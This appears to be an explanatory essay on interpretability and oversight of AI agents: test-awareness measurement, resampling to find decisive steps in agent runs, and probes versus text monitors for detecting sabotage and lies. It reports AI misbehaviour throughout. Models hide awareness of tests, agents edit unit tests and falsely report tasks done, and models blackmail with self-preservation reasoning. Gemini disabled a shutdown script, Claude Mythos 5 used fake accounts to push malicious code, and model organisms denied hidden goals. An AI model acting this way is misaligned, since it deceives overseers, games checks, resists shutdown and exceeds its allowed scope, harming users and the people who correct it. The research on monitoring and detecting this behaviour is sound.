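A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may recognise the test without saying so. Anthropic measured this recognition for Mythos Preview in its automated audits, in which another model invents a scenario and plays the user. Anthropic first removed scenarios that mention testing or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer to the last token before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write. A judge checked the verbalizer's output for signs that the model thought it was being tested. A judge also checked whether the model said so in its replies.

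The model showed no awareness of being tested in 83.0% of the audit turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. It showed awareness in the remaining 7.6%, but didn't mention it in most of them. In one case, the model helped a simulated bank customer who seemed to be considering suicide. In its reasoning, the model treated the customer as real, while the verbalizer's output described a safety test.

A low rate per turn can still affect many conversations. If each of ten turns had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 55% of such conversations would contain at least one. In the audits, 71.3% of separate conversations showed no unspoken awareness, but most full investigations, which contain several conversations, showed some. (Later parts of some investigations discuss testing openly, which may raise that figure.)

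For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts from its own use of Claude Code. Only 7 of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness of being tested, and none showed spoken awareness. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't indicate test awareness in every setting. But ordinary coding is less dramatic than many audit scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that real situations with higher stakes might produce more false suspicion.

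Different measures of test awareness agree only weakly. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared verbalizer descriptions of 300 tokens per transcript, a combination of three probes, and the model's own estimate, when asked, of how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three measures distinguished audits from real use and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but the correlations between them were small. For audits built from real coding sessions, the probes gave about the same scores as for real use, while the other two measures gave clearly higher ones. Either there are several kinds of test awareness or some of the measures are poor, and any single percentage depends heavily on how it was measured.

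To test whether awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic subtracted awareness vectors during the audits. In an early version of Mythos Preview, this moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse by users, while deception increased only slightly. Random vectors had smaller effects. The results for Claude Mythos 5 were weaker. At a lower steering strength, only one of three vectors both reduced spoken awareness and increased misaligned behaviour. Control vectors with no relevant meaning had comparable or smaller effects on misaligned behaviour, so some of the increase may come from the disturbance that steering causes.

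### Changes in behaviour during training

Anthropic was least successful at explaining how training changes a model's behaviour. It took transcripts in which post-trained versions of Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them just before the bad action, and generated continuations with both the original text predictor and the final model. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions increased most during post-training, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. The comparison is imperfect because the text before the cut may already contain subtle misbehaviour, which the text predictor would tend to continue.

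Anthropic then tried to trace these changes to particular features and mostly failed. Finding a feature that promotes cheating and became more active is not enough, because the effects of individual features also changed during post-training. For example, if a feature's activation rises from 2 to 3 while its effect per unit falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its total contribution falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Anthropic also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activation.

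A much simpler method, searching the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behaviour, sometimes found examples that had directly rewarded that behaviour. Anthropic concludes that specific training examples explain at least some of the changes better than a general mechanism inside the model does.

The June card reports somewhat more progress on grader awareness, the model's representation that something will score its work. Anthropic studied a version of Claude Mythos 5 in coding tasks, some of which carried a high risk that the model would learn to please a grading model. In these tasks, the verbalizer's descriptions showed more grader awareness as training went on. Most of these descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed, but some were about how to satisfy it. Probe results supported these measurements, but sparse autoencoder features again failed to detect grader awareness.

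The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness. This made it less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the instructions. Its training reward also fell, which suggests that grader awareness helps produce habits that the graders reward. Steering mainly changed how the model presented its work and left its programming approach much the same.

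Grader awareness can't fully explain even these habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but measured awareness decreased only modestly. No one has yet tested whether grader awareness also makes a model more willing to cheat. Anthropic suggests testing this by steering a model towards grader awareness and counting how often it exploits the scoring.

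## Whether explanations of single steps add up to an explanation of a whole run

Most findings about agents concern one moment in a run, such as a tool call or a destructive command. One could argue that enough of these findings would explain the whole run, because a run consists only of forward passes, random choices of tokens and responses from the environment.

### The argument from factorisation

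Let $c_t$ be the text in the model's context at the start of step $t$, $w_{t,1}, \ldots, w_{t,n_t}$ the tokens the model generates in that step, and $a_t$ the action they contain. The environment is in state $\mathcal{E}_t$ and returns the result $o_t$. The probability of a run of $T$ steps is then

$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \prod_{j=1}^{n_t} p_\theta(w_{t,j} \mid c_t, w_{t,1}, \ldots, w_{t,j-1}) \right] P_{\mathrm{env}}(o_t, \mathcal{E}_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{E}_t, a_t).$$

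The product in brackets contains the next-token probabilities, and the last factor describes the environment. Suppose the bug-fixing agent opens the invoice code with probability 0.8, the machine returns the file with probability 1, and the agent then fixes the rounding with probability 0.5. This path has probability 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4, and there is no other factor to explain.

The formula doesn't need to include stored activations, because the text and the parameters determine them. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted and recomputed the stored keys and values in six small models. Choosing the most probable token each time, the models generated the same 30 tokens as before. In layers that attend only to a recent window of text, recomputing a key from the residual stream also requires the token's position in the window, but that position isn't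 a hidden memory either.

The argument is correct, but it requires each step's explanation to give the probability of every possible action and to hold in every context the agent might have reached. Explaining only the steps that actually happened achieves much less.

### A complete list without the cause

Suppose a researcher has explained all 200 steps of the bug-fixing agent's run. According to the explanation of step 120, the agent edited the test because the text already contained a statement that the test was wrong. The explanation of step 119 refers to a similar statement at step 90. Each explanation takes its context as given, so all 200 may be correct without identifying the step at which a different decision would have saved the invoices.

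Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-service agent that reads a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey at one step, and calls the refund tool at the next. Blaming the tool call misses the earlier decision to obey. Reading the transcript often doesn't reveal the faulty step, since the best language-model judges on a 2025 benchmark identified it only about 14% of the time.

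To find which step mattered, we have to compare the run with what would have happened if that step had been different, and changing a step also changes every later input. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) measures such effects in a search agent by deleting one of the ten documents returned at one step and replaying the run from there. It finds that how useful a document is on its own doesn't predict its effect on the run. The paper attributes every later difference to the missing document, but this is only valid if the agent is deterministic, because otherwise two replays with the same documents could also differ.

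### How errors accumulate

Suppose a set of explanations is right about 95% of an agent's decisions. If the errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all of 50 decisions is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077,$$

or 7.7%. For 200 decisions, the chance is about 1 in 28,500. An even chance of being right about all 200 would require an accuracy of about 99.65% per decision.

If errors are not independent, the share of runs in which the explanations are right about all 50 decisions could be higher or lower than if they were. That share would be 95% if all the errors fell in the same 5% of runs, and zero if every run contained at least one error.

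Accuracy may also be lower on later steps than on early ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed this for models' own decisions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

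Sinha and colleagues then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models did better with long histories but were still affected by errors in them, while Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by the errors. Explanations could also get worse late in a run if they rely on directions whose meaning changes, as the truth direction's did in long conversations.

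*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the usual calculation is too pessimistic because only a few key tokens are hard to get right. With $k$ key tokens out of $n$, it estimates

$$P(\text{all correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If an explanation is right about 95% of five key decisions and always right about the other 45, its chance of being right about all 50 is 77%. But this only works because the average accuracy is now 99.5%. If the average is still 95% and all the errors fall on the five key decisions, the explanation is right about only half of those, and the chance drops to about 3%. Concentrated errors help only if the remaining decisions are easier than the original calculation assumed.

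### Good steps and failed tasks

Agents show a similar gap between steps and whole tasks. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on three simple games for which a program can calculate the best actions at every step. In ListWorld, the agent must delete items from a list, working from left to right. In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a particular value. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid with holes.

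Even where the agents almost never completed the task, more than 60% of their actions were among the best available. An agent that is right 60% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten independent steps all right. Mistakes also do more damage in ListWorld, where a wrong deletion is permanent, than in GridWorld, where an agent can often walk back.

To find out what the agents lacked, Rakhsha and colleagues gave them three kinds of perfect help. A planning aid described a good next subtask, a state-tracking aid described the current situation, and a pruning aid replaced the history with that description. The help usually raised the success rate, but the most useful kind depended on the game.

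| Game | Main effects of the help |
|---|---|
| ListWorld | Pruning the history helped most |
| TreeWorld | State tracking helped most |
| GridWorld | Planning helped, state tracking did little, pruning hurt |

Pruning helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. Larger models tended to gain more from state tracking, and planning helped models of all sizes about equally.

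Suppose an agent in ListWorld has to turn [4, 7, 9, 2] into [4, 9], with items numbered from zero. It deletes item 1, the 7, which moves the 2 from position 3 to position 2. If it then tries to delete item 3, a circuit might show how it copied the number 3 from its original plan, but that explains only this step. The explanation of the run is that the agent lost track of the list, which could also cause different-looking errors at other steps.

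The experiments don't show which internal computation went wrong. The help arrived as text, so an agent might have represented the state correctly and still benefited from seeing it written down. A probe for the current list would help distinguish an agent that has lost the state from one that has it but doesn't use it.

### Resampling as a bridge

Explaining every step is unnecessary if a few steps determine the outcome, and resampling can find those steps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for written reasoning. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

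For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it. In the second group, the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$, and they kept only the continuations in which it differed in meaning from the original. The sentence's importance is

$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\, p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A) \,\right],$$

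where $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer without it. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. If the model is right 90% of the time with a sentence and 50% without it, and there are only two possible answers, the importance is 0.51.

Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than sentences that carried out calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until sentence 13, which introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first. After that, it was much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence did not reveal this shift, because the model had not yet done the calculation that sentence 13 started.

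Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, often the ones about plans and doubts. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. In a separate test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions in later sentences changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect while resampling also includes its indirect effects. The attention results suggest where to look for a mechanism, but the mechanism itself has not yet been identified.

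*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that resampling takes a lot of computation and doesn't link individual sentences to one another. The first objection is sound, since testing every sentence of an average solution takes about 14,400 continuations from the cuts alone. The second is less convincing, because Bogdan and colleagues do estimate such links by counting how often a later sentence still appears when an earlier one changes.

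Researchers might need less computation if they resampled only the steps that a probe flags as important. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used probes to predict whether a reasoning step was needed for the correct answer. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, using activations from before the model had written any later steps, while a language model that read the text was right at most 60% of the time. However, a step that is needed for a correct answer is not necessarily one that turns a run towards failure.

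### When an idea comes back

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model writes the same idea again two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measured the idea's importance using only continuations in which it never returned.

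They applied this method to a blackmail scenario much like the one Anthropic used with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points if blackmail and restraint were equally likely. Sentences that formed a plan were more important.

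These results concern what the models wrote. An internal state related to self-preservation could affect a model's choice whether or not the model writes about self-preservation, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule this out. Testing it would require changing the activations, as Anthropic did with its "desperate" vector.

The replacement text also has to be something the model might have written. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A researcher who tests a step in an agent's run by inserting an artificial thought could therefore wrongly conclude that the step doesn't matter.

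Some runs have no decisive step. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first few sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model chose the wrong answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many choices in the reasoning, including whether to reconsider (the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often). Explaining only the most important sentence would miss most of this effect.

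### Finding the turning point in the invoice run

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's run does have a turning point, and a researcher wants to find it by resampling. For many coding tasks, it is practical to restore the machine's state at each point where resampling begins. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained a coding agent by restoring its environment at up to four steps per run and trying a different action at each. They used 3,472 tasks that had passed a check for consistent results.

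If the risk rises between steps 40 and 80, the researcher makes closer cuts there. The following counts are invented.

| Starting point | Continuations that edit the test |
|---|---|
| Step 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Just before step 60 | 6 of 100 |
| After the agent opens the test file at step 60 | 40 of 100 |
| After it concludes at step 61 that the test is out of date | 64 of 100 |
| Step 80 | 70 of 100 |

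Shah's method can make an irrelevant early step seem to have an effect. It resamples a step and compares the new outcomes with the single outcome of the original run, but every later step can also go differently when the run is repeated from that point. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with a simulated four-step run in which a search result largely determines the outcome. Resampling an irrelevant step before the search changes the average outcome by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, exactly as much as resampling the search itself.

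Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In Mahale's simulation, this rule always picks the step that acts on the search result, not the search itself. The rule reasonably identifies when the outcome became hard to avoid, but not what led to it. Comparing continuations from just before and just after each step, as in the table, separates these two questions. In Mahale's example, this comparison gives 0 for the irrelevant step and 0.45 for the search.

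However, this method cannot show the importance of a step at which the agent always takes the same action. The counts before and after that step will be equal even if the rest of the run depends on the action. To test such a step, the researcher has to force a different action or change the activations.

In the invoice run, opening the test file and concluding that the test is out of date both raise the risk. Suppose the researcher studies the conclusion. In 100 continuations sampled from the point after the file appears, the agent reaches it 60 times. All 100 start from the same activations, so chance determines which ones reach it. An account of the mechanism therefore has to explain why the probability is 60%, not why this particular run reached the conclusion.

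The text is now about 90,000 tokens long, but the researcher can start with the test file because of the jump after step 60. The file contains a comment that the expected total comes from an old price list. To make a matched prompt for patching, the researcher replaces this comment with a neutral one of the same length. An attribution graph limited to the file and the agent's latest reasoning traces the word "outdated" back to the original comment through a feature for obsolete information. Patching confirms that activations at the comment affect this word.

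The last stage is to check whether this explanation predicts the rest of the run. Suppose 64% of continuations edit the test if the agent reaches the conclusion and 4% do if it doesn't. If $p$ is the probability of the conclusion, the probability of the edit is

$$P(\text{edit}) = 0.64\,p + 0.04\,(1 - p).$$

With $p = 0.6$, this gives 40%, as in the table. If suppressing the feature lowers $p$ to 0.1, the formula predicts that 10% of continuations will edit the test. The researcher suppresses the feature only while the agent writes its conclusion and then restores the normal activations, because the 64% and 4% were measured without suppression. A random direction of the same strength serves as a control.

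If about 10 of 100 continuations now edit the test, the explanation has correctly predicted a change that happens 59 steps later. If 40 still edit it, the formula is incomplete. The agent may be finding another reason to blame the test, much as backup heads took over in GPT-2 small.

### What successful composition would require

The worked example explains the mechanism behind only one part of the run. It measures the 64% and the 4% by resampling but doesn't explain what produces them. A fuller explanation would also derive these numbers from what the model does in later steps.

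In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) state formally that combining explanations of a single network's parts recovers the behaviour of the whole if each explanation is detailed enough to reconstruct what its part does. They allow a small error in each part, but small errors can add up over an agent's run. If the predicted probability of any set of actions is off by at most $\delta$ at each step, in every context the agent can reach, the predicted probability of an outcome after $T$ steps can be off by as much as $T\delta$. To guarantee an error of at most 5 percentage points over 200 steps, $\delta$ would have to be at most 0.025 percentage points.

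Few explanations will meet that standard, but a practical test could be less strict. Researchers would explain several steps, predict how often an outcome will follow if they change those steps, and only then run the continuations. The predictions should hold in new runs and be more accurate than those of a language model that has only read the transcript. Researchers would also need to test each step's explanation in the contexts where it will be used, because the tool-call vector that controlled every decision on short prompts was less reliable in long conversations.

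The test of an explanation should include changing two steps at once. Suppose the agent edits a unit test only if it believes the unit test is out of date and overlooks the rounding error. Correcting either mistake prevents the edit, so each seems fully responsible, and adding their effects counts the same failure twice. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In a simulated failure that needed two mistakes, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to equal shares of the true total of 0.91. But a successful explanation should also predict what will happen if both steps change, which a fair division of responsibility doesn't do.

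Anthropic's experiments on destructive actions came close to part of this test, but they began just before the action, so they tested a single decision rather than a chain of decisions. For runs like those with hidden hints, the explanation would have to predict how the probability of the wrong answer rises from sentence to sentence, even though no single sentence is decisive.

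## Choosing between transcripts, probes and mechanisms for safety questions

Explaining one decision in the bug-fixing agent's run took hundreds of continuations, a matched prompt and an attribution graph. Many safety questions can be answered with less work, so it helps to sort the questions before choosing a method.

A recent incident raises four of these safety questions. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, it acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*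 (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

An investigator needs to know what the agent did. Anyone supervising a similar run needs to know what the agent will do next, early enough to stop it. To fix the problem, the developer has to find out why the agent acted as it did. And before a release, somebody has to judge whether the model would act otherwise in conditions that no test has covered. (These questions roughly match the three parts of oversight in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents.)

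| Question | Reading transcripts | Training a probe | Tracing a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Usually answers it, if the record includes tool results | Can point to steps worth reading | Adds almost nothing |
| What will it do next? | Gives some warning, but a model has to read every step | Gives a cheap warning, if there are labelled examples | Too slow during a run |
| Why did it do it? | Suggests causes that a changed prompt can test | Shows what the model represented at the time | Could identify the cause inside the model, at hours per step |
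| Would it act otherwise in untested conditions? | Covers only conditions similar to the tests | Covers only states that are active when someone looks | Could predict a change, but has not yet done so for a whole run |

### What the record can settle

A transcript shows what an agent did only if it includes the commands and their results as well as the agent's own account. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) describes agents that had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created its own text file with the original filename, sent it and reported that the printable label was on its way. The second agent scored higher on task completion, but comparing its report with the tool results shows that the report is false. For the bug-fixing agent, comparing the test file before and after the run would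 reveal the edit in seconds.

Large collections of transcripts take too long for people to read in full. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At five minutes per transcript, a person working full-time would need about 380 years to read what Claude reviewed.

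Supervising a run as it happens takes a similar amount of compute, because a second model has to read each new step, usually with much of the earlier text. A probe uses activations the agent has already computed, so it adds little compute to each step, but it requires access to those activations and many labelled examples. The web-agent probe predicted invalid actions before the model had written anything, although the researchers couldn't trace how the model chose those actions.

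Transcripts are less reliable for explaining an action, and for some questions they can't distinguish the possible answers at all. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. If a model has recognised the test and doesn't say so, both explanations fit the same transcript of good behaviour, even though they imply different behaviour in real use.

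### Start with the simplest method

In December 2025, Neel Nanda announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering of networks. The team now starts from a safety goal and looks for a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would be real evidence of progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probing, and develops something more complex only if these fail. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes and criticises this approach.

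In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal. When told that it would be shut down before finishing, the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They tested this without examining activations, by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the model then always complied. The experiment isn't conclusive, because a firmer instruction might also override a real preference for staying on, but it suggests a cause that a developer can act on.

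Internal tools did better in a case where the model's behaviour was misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to make it less likely to recognise the tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to identify a circuit, and SAE vectors worked no better than simpler ones.

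The change came partly from the team's own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but then found it hard to say how useful the improvement was. Testing SAEs on practical tasks was more informative. The team had expected probes built on a few SAE features to generalize better than ordinary probes to new kinds of text, but they mostly did not.

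*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach judges work both by how well it explains a model and by how much it improves a chosen metric, and that the metric tends to take priority. Work on activations is slower than black-box work but has to beat it on the same metric, so the projects that survive are the ones that do, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. They may confabulate, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description.

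This is a good objection to metrics such as detection accuracy, but a weaker one to metrics that test understanding. For example, researchers can measure how well they predict how often the bug-fixing agent will edit the test once a feature is suppressed, and it is hard to predict this well without knowing something about the cause. The danger is that such tasks take longer to build than a detection benchmark, so fewer people will build them.

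Another reply is that nobody could have justified some breakthroughs in advance. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) points out that people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end and considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption. Potts thinks AI needs deep causal theories for the same reason that epidemiologists need genetics. Such examples are chosen with hindsight and don't show which of today's unpromising projects deserves support, but they do suggest that a field shouldn't put all its effort into work that is useful within months. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It advises exploring for a fixed period, typically a couple of weeks, and then checking the findings on a real task.

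### A probe against monitors that read text

Detecting sabotage by agents is a natural proxy task because a probe can be compared directly with a model that reads the transcript. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Its probes are trained to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. A model's beliefs are hard to establish, so nearly all of the training data consists of statements that contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the text. These statements can be labelled from the text, so the same examples can be used for any model.

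The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts. The researchers made about three quarters of them by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a "Yes" or "No" reply to a conversation from an existing dataset. An honest answer followed by "No" is a falsehood, and so is a false answer followed by "Yes", so the reply alone doesn't reveal the label. Using Claude Fable 5 as the reference, the researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

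To monitor an agent, they append a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They then supply both possible replies and compare the probe's scores:

$$s = f(\text{No}) - f(\text{Yes}),$$

where $f$ is the probe's estimate that the reply is a falsehood. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has just edited the test, and the probe gives 0.9 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes". The step scores 0.7. After a harmless look at the invoice code, the values might be 0.1 and 0.8, for a score of −0.7. The simplest probes read one token of the reply. The more complex ones combine many tokens and six layers, and learn from the training data how to weight them.

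The agents in the tests had an ordinary task from the user and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. A judge model marked the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as positive, and all other steps, including those in honest runs, counted as negative. The rival monitors were language models that read the transcript up to the current step, but not the agent's reasoning or system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose monitors that couldn't see the agent's reasoning because they expect written reasoning to become less useful for oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) supports this expectation, reporting that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what frontier models are doing.

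| Benchmark | Best probe (AUROC) | Best text monitor (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 14 scenarios | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena, 628 tasks | 98.0% | 97.6% |

These small differences in AUROC can correspond to larger ones at a practical threshold, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would raise far too many alarms. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless steps trigger an alarm, the best probe on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The probe also cost far less to run. Detection improved with more training data, without levelling off, and was generally better in larger models.

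The comparison favours the probe in some respects. The probe's activations come from everything in the agent's context, including the system prompt, whereas the text monitors had to infer the side task from the actions. This difference doesn't fully explain the probe's advantage, because a probe that only detected the hidden instruction would also flag the steps before the side task began. Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the open-weight ones, mainly because their providers blocked many requests. On BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", since a vaguer question produced too many false alarms in long runs. Someone supervising a real agent may not know what to ask about.

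### The same words, true and false

A transcript can't reveal a lie if an honest model would have written the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property. These models had a hidden goal and a habit of denying it. The researchers asked two of them about a goal that only one had, and both denied having it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%.

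Across eight models of this kind, the probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five, just over 80% for two, and 63% for a model trained to hide its mathematical ability. A much simpler method is to ask the model whether it responded truthfully and compare the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with 90.8% for the probe. It is the kind of baseline the DeepMind team wants researchers to try first. In the sabotage tests, however, the best probes caught more than this method at the 1% false-alarm rate.

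One of the eight models had learned to steer business customers towards renting processors from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with users of the free version. The probe detected 99.7% of its denials to business customers. When free users asked, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these replies, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal.

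If that is right, the probe worked correctly both times, but a developer who tested only the free version would have found nothing. Any probe is of limited use for the question about untested conditions, because it reads only the model's current state, not the state a different system prompt would produce.

### From token scores to an alarm

A probe that scores single tokens needs a rule for turning those scores into a verdict on the whole run. In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues use the highest one,

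$$S = \max_{t} p(h_t),$$

where $p(h_t)$ is the probe's score at token $t$ of the agent's text. Anthropic's feature monitoring uses the same rule, which has the same weakness here: a high score is more likely to occur by chance in a long run.

The benchmark has 477 office and shopping tasks in simulated apps, each with some pressure to mislead the user, such as a quota that runs out or an order from a supposed superior. Gemini 3.8 Flash decided, by three votes, whether the agent's report contradicted the record of what the agent had seen and done. Among runs with a clear verdict, the share judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The labels describe behaviour, so a report counts as "falsification" if it makes an explicit claim that the record contradicts, which could include an honest mistake. In FIBS, by contrast, the model is supposed to know that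 the statement is false.

The source of the labels limits what a probe can show. If a judge model can label every example by reading the transcript, a probe trained on those labels may only reproduce the judge's opinion with less compute. Evidence that the probe detects something beyond the text has to come from cases like the identical denials. For the AgentDecept probe, Zhang and colleagues ran the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations, so their results don't describe the internal state of the agent that wrote the report.

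On real runs by Gemini agents, with 37 positive and 295 negative cases, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. Yet at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 7 of the 37. The two rates have different units, because the probe has the whole run in which to catch a falsification, while the false-alarm rate applies to every turn. If false alarms are independent and occur at rate $f$ per turn, the chance that an honest run of $n$ turns triggers at least one is

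$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

The detection rates in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, whose runs averaged 16 turns. The other values are calculated from the formula. For longer runs, each agent step counts as one turn.

| False alarms per turn | False reports caught | Honest runs flagged, 16 turns | Honest runs flagged, 200 turns | False alarms in 5,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% | 87% | 50 |
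| 2% | 56.8% | 28% | 98% | 100 |
| 5% | 100% | 56% | nearly all | 250 |

In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so a larger share of honest runs would go unflagged. The expected number in the last column would stay the same.

Harmful steps are also rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents for 200 steps each, and 20 of the 200,000 steps are harmful. A probe that catches 18 of them with a 1% false-alarm rate also flags about 2,000 harmless steps, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.026% per step, or one in 3,900, for an honest 200-step run to have only a 5% chance of any false alarm. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of data. The 295 negative runs in AgentDecept contain about 4,700 turns if they are of average length, so one or two unusual turns would determine the probe's threshold for that rate.

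An alarm with so many false positives can still be useful as a filter. In the example, a slower but better monitor would have to read about 2,000 steps instead of 200,000. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a simple scan removed about 98% of them before Claude read the rest. Anthropic's feature monitoring during training also passes flagged transcripts to a second stage. However, the second stage can't catch harmful steps that the filter misses.

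### Evidence for outside reviewers

Deciding whether a model is safe to use includes judging whether it would behave well in new conditions, and outsiders have little evidence for that judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that expected harm from misalignment limited to particular contexts is low. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The Bird Labs model is a small, artificial example of the second limitation.

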